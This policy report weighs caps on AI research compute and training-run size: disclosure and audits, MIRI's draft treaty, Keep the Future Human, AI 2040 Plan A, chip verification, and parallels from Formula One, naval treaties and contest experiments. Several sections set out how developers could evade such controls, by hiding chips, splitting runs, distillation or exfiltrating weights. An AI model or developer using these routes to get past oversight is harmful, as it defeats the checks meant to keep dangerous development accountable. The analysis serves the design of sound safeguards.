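Larsen and Dean would first add the disclosure to the safety framework that large developers must already publish under California's SB 53. The penalties under that law are small, so they want to move the figures as soon as possible into financial filings or a law with heavier penalties. They expect a chief executive who could face serious consequences for a false report would check it more carefully.

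American securities regulators have shown interest in AI companies' figures. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) describes an October interview in which David Woodcock, enforcement director of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stressed accurate disclosure and promised enforcement against companies that fell short. But the SEC focuses on whether investors understand what they are buying. Unless a rule defined safety research, a company could report its finances honestly to investors and still use a generous definition of the term.

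Legal liability also works best against deliberate lies by company leaders. Larsen and Dean warn that staff could hide work from their own leaders, or that a company could drift into work that met the letter of the cap but defeated its purpose. They would have developers state explicitly that they aren't doing the kinds of work most likely to cause this problem. A false statement would be easier to prove than a bad classification.

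The six leading AI developers that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, directly quotes a White House statement on the meeting where they agreed to this. The promises concern the safety and security of models and don't mention compute. An auditor who checked compute would also need access to job logs, data centers and rental contracts.

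A company that gives an auditor access voluntarily can usually end that access. Readers of the August post by AI Futures Project pointed to METR's access to Anthropic, which is voluntary. One argued that a company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm, then restrict access when an audit threatened its training plans. Another compared this with banking, where the law gives examiners a right of access that a bank can't withdraw. A two-week reporting cycle would at least reveal a withdrawal quickly, but rivals would then have to decide whether to keep slowing down without the missing figures.

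Government support could make auditors less dependent on the companies. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI testing and standards. It also wants the center to lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology and build a data center designed to let outsiders check the work done there. These recommendations suggest that the basic measurements may be possible today, but that reliable enforcement against a determined cheater needs more development.

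### Objections and responses

The US government might not have the legal power to impose a cap. AI Futures Project wrote in August that the government could require companies to slow down with almost no preparation. A reader replied that no federal statute mentions how companies divide their compute, and that the relevant emergency powers would fit poorly because Congress designed them for other purposes, such as increasing wartime production. The reader estimated that a new law and its rules would take four to six years. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Even if Congress acted that quickly, the agency in charge would need auditors who could understand a developer's systems.

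Developers could adopt VCAD without waiting for a law, but a voluntary cap is harder. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction on output or innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so the law firm recommends involving the government and possibly seeking a new exemption. A developer could avoid this legal problem by publishing its compute shares or limiting its own research without an agreement, but it would lose the main advantage of a common rule.

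IFP disagrees with Larsen and Dean about when a limit should apply. Its proposal would redirect a company's resources only after the company crossed a threshold, and progress could still be much faster than today. The policy experts who proposed this, writing in Noahpinion, aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, partly because the government might regulate badly. They also want to avoid policies that put more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

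The disagreement depends mostly on how much warning there will be. A conditional rule would not slow anyone down if the danger never came, but it could take effect too late if capabilities jumped within weeks. It could also bind one developer while a rival just below the threshold carried on, as Lifland notes about conditional limits in general. The 15 percent cap avoids both problems by applying to everyone from a fixed date, but it would slow AI development even if the danger turned out to be small. Lifland argues that either approach needs audited compute figures, so developers could build the reporting system before anyone settled the argument about the cap.

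A cap on American companies could also reduce their lead over Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind. If they kept advancing at the same speed, a year's delay in American development would put them ahead. But ChinaTalk expects them to slow down too, because they learn from American models and methods, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. It also argues that giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than people expect, since each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If the second argument is right, however, the cap in Larsen and Dean's plan would provide little extra time, because it would slow progress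 only a little.

By early December, no leading developer appeared to have adopted the 15 percent cap or published figures in the form that Larsen and Dean propose. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI instead published the perplexity of its base models over time, asked other developers to do the same and suggested the measure as a guide for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. It captures gains from better methods that a count of chips would miss, but it comes from models that already exist, so it gives less warning than a compute report.

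Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. An evaluator with regular access to a company's systems could check whether the company's reported compute use was plausible. To audit that figure, the evaluator would need the company's full job records and a list of its data centers and rental contracts.

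## How would limits on the size of training runs work, and how long would they hold?

A cap on the size of training runs is simpler than a cap on research compute because nobody has to judge what each job is for. The proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP per run. Better training methods would weaken any of these limits each year.

### What the main proposals would limit

*Taking control* (2023) recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed the same number. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that fears human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task, with today's methods.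 Their draft treaty has different rules for runs of different sizes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports it in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

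By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and to leave a margin for better methods. Governments can't recall older models that anyone can download, but the limit on further training is meant to stop developers from improving them substantially.

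A technical body could propose changes to the limits, and its director could make urgent changes immediately. The urgent changes would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep them. If the two governments disagreed, the old limit would stay in force but become less strict in effect as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues expect the treaty might have to last for decades, until years of research have solved the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

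*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised 2025) would allow much larger runs. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a model may run at 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Governments could raise the caps only by international agreement. The training cap probably wouldn't have stopped any model released so far, since estimates for GPT-6 Astra fall between 1.2 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre would also give developers a financial reason to stay well below the caps. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, but models at no more than a tenth of the caps would be exempt from this stricter liability.

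AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its main numerical limits apply to total computing power. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure and halt all new training runs while they negotiate, then later resume training under supervision. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, reports that production of computing hardware is then allowed to grow at most fourfold a year, and that the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Dwarkesh estimates that AI computing capacity roughly triples each year, so the growth limit would matter only if production grew faster than it does now, for example because robots built the factories.

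Plan A also leaves many decisions to later negotiation. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that each side can see all of the other's research, and they discuss banning anything that worries them. In the mid-2030s, the two sides pause development at AI that outperforms top human experts. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like it happening.

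### How would anyone check?

A regulator has to confirm that developers have described their declared runs accurately and that nobody is training a large model on undeclared chips. With a cap on the size of training runs, auditors can skip much of the work of sorting research by purpose, but they still have to find all the chips.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each country would register the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could falsely report chips as broken and use them elsewhere. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center.

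Much of the verification requires little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing security cameras to make sure none leave. Chips that reported their own location would reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues think that built-in controls reliable enough to replace physical inspection would take two to five years to develop.

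The limit was set at 16 chips partly because of how long a secret run would take. Under optimistic assumptions, with chips using a fast, less precise number format and achieving half their top speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The table applies the same assumptions to larger groups of chips. These assumptions make training more than three times as fast as in the earlier example of a 10^26 run on 100,000 chips.

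| Hidden H100 chips | How hard they are to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A higher cap is much easier to enforce. A developer would have to hide about 10,000 chips to exceed 10^26 FLOP within four months, and intelligence agencies could probably find that many. It would have to hide only 100 to exceed 10^24 in the same time. But slightly exceeding the lower cap would produce a much weaker model than slightly exceeding the higher one.

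The developer of a declared run above 10^22 FLOP would give inspectors access to all its code and training data, and an estimate of the compute the run would use. Inspectors would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and could ask for copies of the model during training. This would expose valuable secrets to foreign inspectors. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a draft design that would reduce the problem. Devices attached to the network would record the data moving between chips, and computers with no outside connection would examine the records. Other hardware could repeat parts of the work to check that the results matched. The design wouldn't require the two countries to agree on a chip they both trusted.

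Plan A would physically separate training from other uses. Some data centers would only run approved models for customers, while others would handle training and research under the supervision of US and Chinese auditors. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* explains that the research centers would log their activities and could send out only about one megabyte per second. At that rate, copying out a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, so a thief would have trouble doing it unnoticed.

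Parts of AI verification systems are already in trials, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo promotes this technology, so it has an interest in presenting the systems as workable. Nobody has shown that they can detect cheating by a government with a large budget.

### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

A cap limits how much calculation goes into a model, but what developers get from that calculation improves each year. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after t years matches what used to take

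cap × g^t

Suppose a government sets a cap of 10^26 FLOP and leaves it unchanged for two years. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the cap can then achieve what would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP when the cap was set. That figure rises to 36 × 10^26 FLOP if efficiency grows sixfold each year, and to 256 × 10^26 FLOP if it grows sixteenfold.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. After two years, a training run at a fixed cap could therefore match the performance of one that would have needed 3 to 28 times as much compute at the start. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon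 Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrived at a similar rate of about 3.5 times a year.

Estimates from December 2025 were higher, at about sixfold a year in newer work by Ho and colleagues and about sixteenfold in an analysis by MIRI's team. Differences in what researchers measure can explain part of such a gap. A developer that only wants to match an older model can copy known techniques and train on a stronger model's answers, so the compute needed to catch up may fall faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier. The speed of catching up matters a great deal for a cap because it determines when a permitted run can reproduce a model that the cap would have banned.

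Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The last column of the table shows how many years after that release a run of 10^24 FLOP could match it, if the yearly gain continued.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^26 run matches after two years | Years until a 10^24 run matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 5.7 |
| 3.5 times | 12 × 10^26 | 5.0 |
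| 6 times | 36 × 10^26 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 256 × 10^26 | 2.2 |

Even MIRI's strict limit would therefore stop being effective within a few years if training methods kept improving. *Taking control* proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in late 2023, and MIRI proposed the same number in late 2025. If methods improved threefold a year, a training run of that size could do as much in late 2025 as one nine times larger could in late 2023.

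A regulator could lower the cap each year to compensate, but it would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. At the threefold rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them both impractical and wrong.

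Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps that a regulator can't plan for. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery that large could suddenly weaken a cap.

For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty would also ban research into better methods for general AI. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a compute limit last. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Monitoring researchers would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and new methods are easier to hide than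 data centers.

### Other ways around the limit

#### More compute for each answer

A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. If a model attempts a hard problem 100 times and picks the best solution, it uses about 100 times as much compute as a single attempt, but none of that compute counts as training. Scher and colleagues accept that growing use of this method could undermine their plan. They argue for stopping before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use such a model as well.

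Aguirre's limit on running speed addresses this directly, but it still allows a lot of computation. A model running at the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would use 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, as much as the cap allows for training. *Keep the Future Human* suggests enforcing the limit by letting chips connect only to others on an approved list.

#### Learning from a stronger model

Through distillation, developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, giving it abilities that would otherwise take much more compute to acquire. They could train new models this way from ones that predate a cap, many of which would be available to anyone because their weights have been published. MIRI's limit on further training covers only changes to the old model itself, so inspectors would have to use the list of approved methods to stop a new model from learning too much from it.

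Aguirre would count the teacher model's compute toward the student's total. If training the teacher took 9 × 10^26 FLOP, his cap would leave at most 10^26 for generating the student's training data and training the student. Keep the Future Human also counts the teacher's own teachers, and so on, back to where a person made significant changes to the data. Auditors would have to decide which changes were significant. Aguirre also proposes "attested training", in which a developer produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute behind a model. This would make it easier to trace a model's chain of teachers.

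#### Many smaller runs

A developer could evade a cap of 10^26 FLOP by training a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then continuing its training in a "new" run of the same size. A regulator can prevent this by adding up the compute used in successive runs. It would have more trouble with a developer that trained ten separate models for different fields, such as programming and biology, and used a program to send each question to the right one. Together the models could use 10^27 FLOP without any of them breaking the cap. How well such a collection could replace one large model is uncertain, since a single model can combine knowledge from many fields.

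A developer could also spread one run over many small sites. MIRI's draft treaty counts chips that work together as a single group, even if they are in different buildings, and limits the total memory of an unmonitored group to that of 16 H100s. The memory limit makes it harder to divide a large model's training among small groups, because a large model takes up a lot of memory.

### Would a run cap slow the search for better methods?

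The rates in the table come from years in which developers could run experiments of almost any size. A cap could slow the discovery of better methods, and so stay effective for longer, if finding them requires large experiments, but not if they come from ideas that researchers can test with little compute.

A cap near today's largest training runs would probably slow the search for better methods very little. A developer couldn't test new methods in runs above the cap, but most experiments are far smaller than a final training run. The cap could also speed up research slightly by freeing compute for experiments. Suppose a developer uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, and a tenth of that for final training runs. If the cap freed all the compute from those final runs, the developer would have 11 percent more for experiments. In Gan's model, where quadrupling research compute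 doubles the pace of research, this would speed up research by about 5 percent.

MIRI's limits would affect experiments much more. Any run above 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10^26 run, would need approval and could use only methods already on the list, so researchers could not legally test a new method at that scale until the treaty's technical body had approved it. The draft's research ban would also forbid many smaller tests, although inspectors might never learn of them.

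*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives a reason to expect improvement in methods to depend on compute. In its theory, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The paper tested this by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that task length rose with training compute in the same way in both. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't show directly that experiments produce better methods. If the theory is right, slowing the growth of all compute would also slow improvement in methods, but a cap on training runs that let total compute keep growing might not.

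*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that AI methods could improve rapidly once AI systems do the research. Each improvement would produce better AI researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. New ideas normally get harder to find, but Eth and Davidson think this feedback could be strong enough to overcome that. Copies of a model permitted under the limit could then keep improving methods without any larger training run.

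The disagreement is partly about how often major advances work at small scale. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks there have been few sudden leaps in model design that work with far less compute than the leading models use. If so, a low cap could hold for longer than the table suggests. But a treaty meant to last for decades would give researchers many chances to find such a leap.

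Under Plan A, regulators would slow the development of new methods and let most improvement come from larger training runs, because governments can see and count chips, while methods leak to secret projects. The AI Futures Project roughly guesses that 67 percent of progress in methods would leak if nearly all research were public, and 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centers. It still prefers publication, partly so that outsiders could check whether each project was safe.

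### What happens when the limit ends?

Critics argue that caps only postpone progress and then release it all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures the resulting overhang by how much leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities once the rules allowed it. The unused resource may be chips (a hardware overhang) or better methods (a software overhang).

Suppose a developer has just enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP when a cap of that size takes effect. Its stock of chips then grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has estimated for OpenAI. When the cap ends two years later, the developer can use about 4.8 times as much compute as it used for its latest capped model. If efficiency triples each year, it also improves ninefold over that period. But the developer has already used the better methods in its capped models, so they don't add to the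 jump from its last capped model to its first uncapped one.

A complete halt to training would create a larger overhang. After two years, the developer would start using the extra chips and the better methods together, for a jump of 4.8 × 9, or about 44 times. Lifland fears this kind of burst if regulators delay training runs but not research on methods.

In both cases, the developer ends up roughly where it would have been without the limit. The extra danger comes from getting there suddenly, without first learning from intermediate models what might go wrong. The hardware overhang might also be smaller than in the example, because developers that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. Epoch AI expects that, even without a cap, each tenfold increase in a project's scale will add about a year to construction.

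If a strict treaty collapsed after many years, the size of training runs could jump enormously. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* projects that a US national project could bring together the equivalent of 27 million H100s and use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which is 300,000 times MIRI's cap. Such a project might struggle to find enough electricity, but even a small fraction of that compute would far exceed the cap.

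One remedy is to raise the cap gradually. If the cap in the earlier example doubled every six months after the first two years, the developer would take about 2.6 years to use up its hardware overhang. Each increase would be small enough for evaluators to study the new models before the next one. This works only while governments can enforce the cap, so it offers no protection if an agreement breaks down.

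Limits on chip production would help even then, because they would restrict how many chips a country could use. Plan A's limit is too loose for this purpose, since fourfold annual growth allows a sixteenfold increase in two years. With 5 billion H100-equivalents, the United States could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 20 seconds if it could divide the work perfectly. The plan's safety would therefore depend on auditors and on other countries' ability to respond quickly to a violation.

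Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would require dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against it, accepting a shorter warning time so that people could keep safely using existing AI models.

Limits on research compute, such as the 15 percent cap, deal with the software overhang by slowing the discovery of methods. But developers could still buy chips to serve customers, and could use those chips for research as soon as the limit ended. If a developer raised the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 15 back to 64 percent, its research compute would more than quadruple without any new chips.

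## What happened when other competitions capped spending or equipment?

Racing teams, navies and volunteers in economics experiments have competed under limits on money or equipment. Formula One's rules are the closest to the proposals for AI, because they limit computing power as well as spending.

### Formula One's two caps

Formula One's governing body, the FIA, has capped teams' spending since 2021. The financial regulations in the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026) set the cap at $215 million for a season of up to 24 races and let each team decide how to divide its spending. The stated aims are competitive balance, fairness and the teams' financial stability.

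Formula 1's cost cap excludes marketing, property, and the pay of drivers and the three other highest-paid employees. It also excludes health and safety costs, so a team can't free up money for its car by cutting them. For some shared costs, such as electricity used by both the racing team and another business, the team has to prove how much belongs to the other business. An AI regulator could similarly count ambiguous research as capabilities work unless the developer proved otherwise.

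The FIA also requires a team that buys from a related company to count the contract price or the fair value, whichever is higher, toward its spending cap. A similar rule would make it harder for an AI developer to get around a cap by buying cheap compute from its parent company, though someone would still have to estimate the fair value when there is no clear market price.

Four senior managers, including the chief executive and the technical director, sign a declaration that the team's figures are accurate, and an outside audit firm assesses those figures. The team must also keep five years of accounts and emails for inspectors. A team that overspends by 2 percent or more loses championship points, while a smaller overspend can bring a lighter penalty.

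Red Bull broke Formula 1's budget cap in 2021, the cap's first year. According to Jackson's *Red Bull receive penalty for 2021 budget cap breach*, the team overspent by £1.864 million, or about 1.6 percent, though a correctly applied tax credit would have reduced that to about 0.4 percent. The mistakes involved items such as catering, unused parts and apprenticeships, and the FIA found no evidence of bad faith. It fined Red Bull $7 million and cut the team's aerodynamic testing by 10 percent. Motor Sport Magazine reports that the cut lasted 12 months and that the FIA can't deduct points in a negotiated penalty.

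Red Bull received its penalty in October 2022, ten months after its driver Max Verstappen had won the 2021 drivers' title on the last lap of the last race. Verstappen kept the title. The head of the rival team McLaren called such a breach cheating, while the head of Red Bull insisted that the team had gained nothing. In an AI race, a penalty ten months late might do little good if the developer had already used the extra compute to get ahead.

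According to Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?*, the FIA found that all ten teams complied with the cap in 2022 and 2023. The base cap was $135 million from 2023 to 2025. It rose to $215 million in 2026, partly because it now covers some previously exempt costs.

#### A compute cap in use

Teams design their cars with wind tunnels and with computer simulations of the air flowing around them. The operational regulations, another part of FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), limit both. They measure simulation compute in units that combine the number of processor cores, their clock speed and the time they run:

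units = cores × clock speed in GHz × hours

The standard allowance is 6 million units for each of the year's six testing periods, which last about eight to ten weeks. A team could use it to run 2,000 cores at 3 GHz for 1,000 of the 1,344 hours in eight weeks. Teams that place higher in the championship get less:

| Championship place | Share of standard allowance | Compute (million units) | New designs simulated | Wind tunnel runs |
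|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 4.2 | 1,400 | 224 |
| 4th | 85% | 5.1 | 1,700 | 272 |
| 7th | 100% | 6.0 | 2,000 | 320 |
| 10th or lower, or a new team | 115% | 6.9 | 2,300 | 368 |

The FIA limits both compute and the number of new designs, so a team with more efficient software can simulate each design with less compute or in more detail but can't test more designs. An AI regulator could likewise limit the number of large experiments, which would partly offset improvements in methods. But it would have to define a new experiment, and even for the shape of a car, the FIA needs several pages to define a new design.

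The compute allowance covers only the solver, the program that calculates the airflow, so teams can analyze the results with machine learning without using their allowance. The allowance counts cores and clock speed instead of operations, which gives an advantage to teams whose processors do more work per cycle. The FIA limits this advantage by requiring that any hardware a team uses also be available to its rivals. Until 2028, teams must also run the solver on ordinary processors, not graphics chips.

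Each team declares its hardware, including the location and number of cores, and reports its use within 14 days of the end of each period. Work by contractors and related companies counts toward the team's total. Independent inspectors visit occasionally, and teams must store the shapes they simulate for two years unless the FIA agrees that they can delete them earlier. The FIA also revises the limits periodically as simulation methods advance, much as a regulator might lower a cap on training runs.

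A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from later allowances. If it makes 325 wind tunnel runs when its limit is 320, it may make at most 270 in the next period. This penalty usually takes effect within a few months, while the penalty for overspending can take much longer because the FIA has to review a full year of accounts first.

### Does a safety rule want a closer race?

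The last-placed team in Formula 1 is allowed 64 percent more aerodynamic testing than the champion. The FIA resets the allowances twice a year as the standings change. As The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026* explains, McLaren began 2026 with the tightest limits because it had won in 2025. Haas fell from sixth to eighth between the middle and the end of 2025, so it gained 32 wind tunnel runs and 200 simulated designs per testing period.

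Race results don't clearly show how well the two caps work. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, even though its penalty had cut its testing to 63 percent of the standard allowance for most of that season. McLaren, which finished fourth among the teams that year, then won the next two team championships. The FIA would hope for that kind of change, but McLaren might have caught up without the caps. The FIA introduced very different technical rules in 2022, and teams often draw closer under stable rules as they learn from one another's cars. Without a similar championship that has no caps for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the caps.

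Even if the limits bring teams closer together, which is good for a sport, the same effect may be bad for AI safety. Competitive pressure is strongest between developers that are nearly level, and a regulator that gave trailing developers larger compute allowances could bring the whole field closer together.

A sliding scale would also slow the leader, which helps if the most advanced developer creates most of the danger. It would make a lead less valuable too, because a developer that got ahead would face a tighter limit. That limit would counteract the self-reinforcing early lead that Choi and colleagues describe. Which effect matters more depends on how decisive a small lead is and whether laggards can also cause a disaster.

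### Naval treaties between the wars

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building large new battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three countries scrap or cancel nearly 1.9 million tons of large warships. The Washington Naval Treaty, which they signed with France and Italy in February 1922, followed most of his plan. It set these limits on each country's total tonnage:

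| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five signatories agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty ended some well-advanced projects. For example, the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* as a target when it was about three quarters complete. Voters wanted smaller military budgets, so governments might have canceled some of the ships anyway, which makes the total savings hard to estimate.

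#### Where the rivalry went

The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster type of warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a country could build. All five navies soon built cruisers at or near the maximum size, so the limit also served as a target. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruiser numbers at a conference in Geneva in 1927. They and Japan capped total cruiser tonnage in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, eight years after the first treaty.

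The battleship limits also helped aircraft carriers develop. The United States and Japan each built two large carriers from unfinished hulls that the treaty would otherwise have made them scrap. In the Second World War, carriers proved more important than battleships in the Pacific. A cap on the size of AI training runs could similarly push developers toward a method that turns out to matter more than size.

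Japan also designed ships around the limits in the London treaty, which restricted cruisers with 8-inch guns more tightly than those with guns of up to 6.1 inches. Japan gave its *Mogami*-class cruisers 6.1-inch guns but designed them so that it could fit 8-inch guns later, which it did after the treaties had expired. It declared that the ships would displace 8,500 tons, but they were much heavier.

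Pressure to fit as much fighting power as possible into the weight allowed by the London treaty led Japanese ship designers to give up a margin of safety. The treaty didn't count most warships under 600 tons, so Japan designed torpedo boats below that limit and gave them the weapons of a larger ship, which made them top-heavy. In March 1934, one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm, and most of its crew died. The Japanese navy then had to rebuild many other ships to make them more stable.

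#### What the countries told each other

Under the Washington treaty, each country had to tell the others when it approved a new battleship or carrier, when it laid the keel and when it completed the ship. It also had to give the ship's displacement and main dimensions. The treaty didn't provide for inspectors, so the countries relied on one another's figures, on naval attachés and on spies.

Japan's naval leaders increasingly resented having a lower limit than the United States and Britain. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement. The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty that year without Japan. The new treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept those on the size of individual ships. It also strengthened disclosure, requiring each country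 to announce its building program every year and to give the details of a ship at least four months before laying its keel.

The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 let its members exceed its limits on ship size if a country outside the treaty did so. In early 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to confirm that it wasn't building battleships over 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, and within months the three governments raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had already secretly begun building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns.

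Japan's secrecy therefore led its rivals to raise their limit, as supporters of disclosure would predict. But if Japan had answered honestly, its rivals would have learned of a ship far larger than any of theirs, and they would probably have raised the limit anyway, perhaps by more. Disclosure can reassure rivals only if a country has kept to the limit.

### Contests in the laboratory

In a typical contest experiment, volunteers receive some money and bid part of it to win a prize. Everyone pays their bid, even if they lose. Researchers can change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with a racing championship or a navy.

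#### Spending more than theory predicts

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments in which equal players competed in a Tullock contest. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than the theory predicts. The median excess across all 30 was 72 percent, and in some experiments players lost money on average.

The excess grows with the number of players. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, it was 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. If four equal developers competed for a prize of 90, each would in theory spend 16.9 and expect to gain 5.6. If each spent 61 percent more than that, they would spend about 109 in total, and each would expect to lose 4.7.

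Part of the excess comes from mistakes and part from a wish to win for its own sake. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40 percent of players bid for a prize worth nothing, knowing that they would have to pay their bids. Company leaders may also enjoy winning, but they have more time and advice than a student in a laboratory, and their investors may object to losses.

#### Limits on equal players

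In another of Sheremeta's experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120. In theory, each player should spend 22.5. Some players received 60 to bid with and others received 40, which shouldn't affect their spending because both amounts are well above 22.5. But players who received 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those who received 40 spent 21.0, or 28 percent less.

A cap that looks too loose to matter could therefore still reduce spending by ruling out the highest bids. But the players with the lower maximum also had less money, which may have made them more careful. To separate the two effects, an experiment could give every player 60 and forbid some of them to bid more than 40.

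#### Limits on unequal players

*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested whether a spending cap can raise total spending by unequal rivals, as Che and Gale's theory predicts. The experiment divided 240 participants recruited at the University of Bonn among five versions of an all-pay auction. In each pair, the prize was worth 180 to the stronger player and 60 to the weaker one. Participants played 40 rounds, switching roles after 20.

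In one version, players could bid up to 200, which was too high to restrict any sensible bid. In another, they could bid at most 29. These are the average bids in the second half of each role, after players had had time to learn:

| | Theory, no effective cap | Observed, no effective cap | Theory, cap of 29 | Observed, cap of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 30 | 33.3 | 29 | 25.2 |
| Weaker player | 10 | 12.4 | 29 | 20.2 |
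| Both together | 40 | 45.7 | 58 | 45.4 |

As predicted, the weaker player bid more under the cap, by an average of 63 percent. But the stronger player's average bid fell by 24 percent, and total spending barely changed. Theory predicted that both players would always bid the full 29, but weaker players bid nothing in about a fifth of the rounds, and some stronger players also bid below the cap. Since nobody could bid above 29, every departure from the prediction lowered the total, which may explain part of the result.

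With a looser cap of 53, the pair spent 52.8 on average. The difference from 45.7 wasn't statistically significant, but with only six independent groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues warn that unwanted increases in spending may appear only under mild caps.

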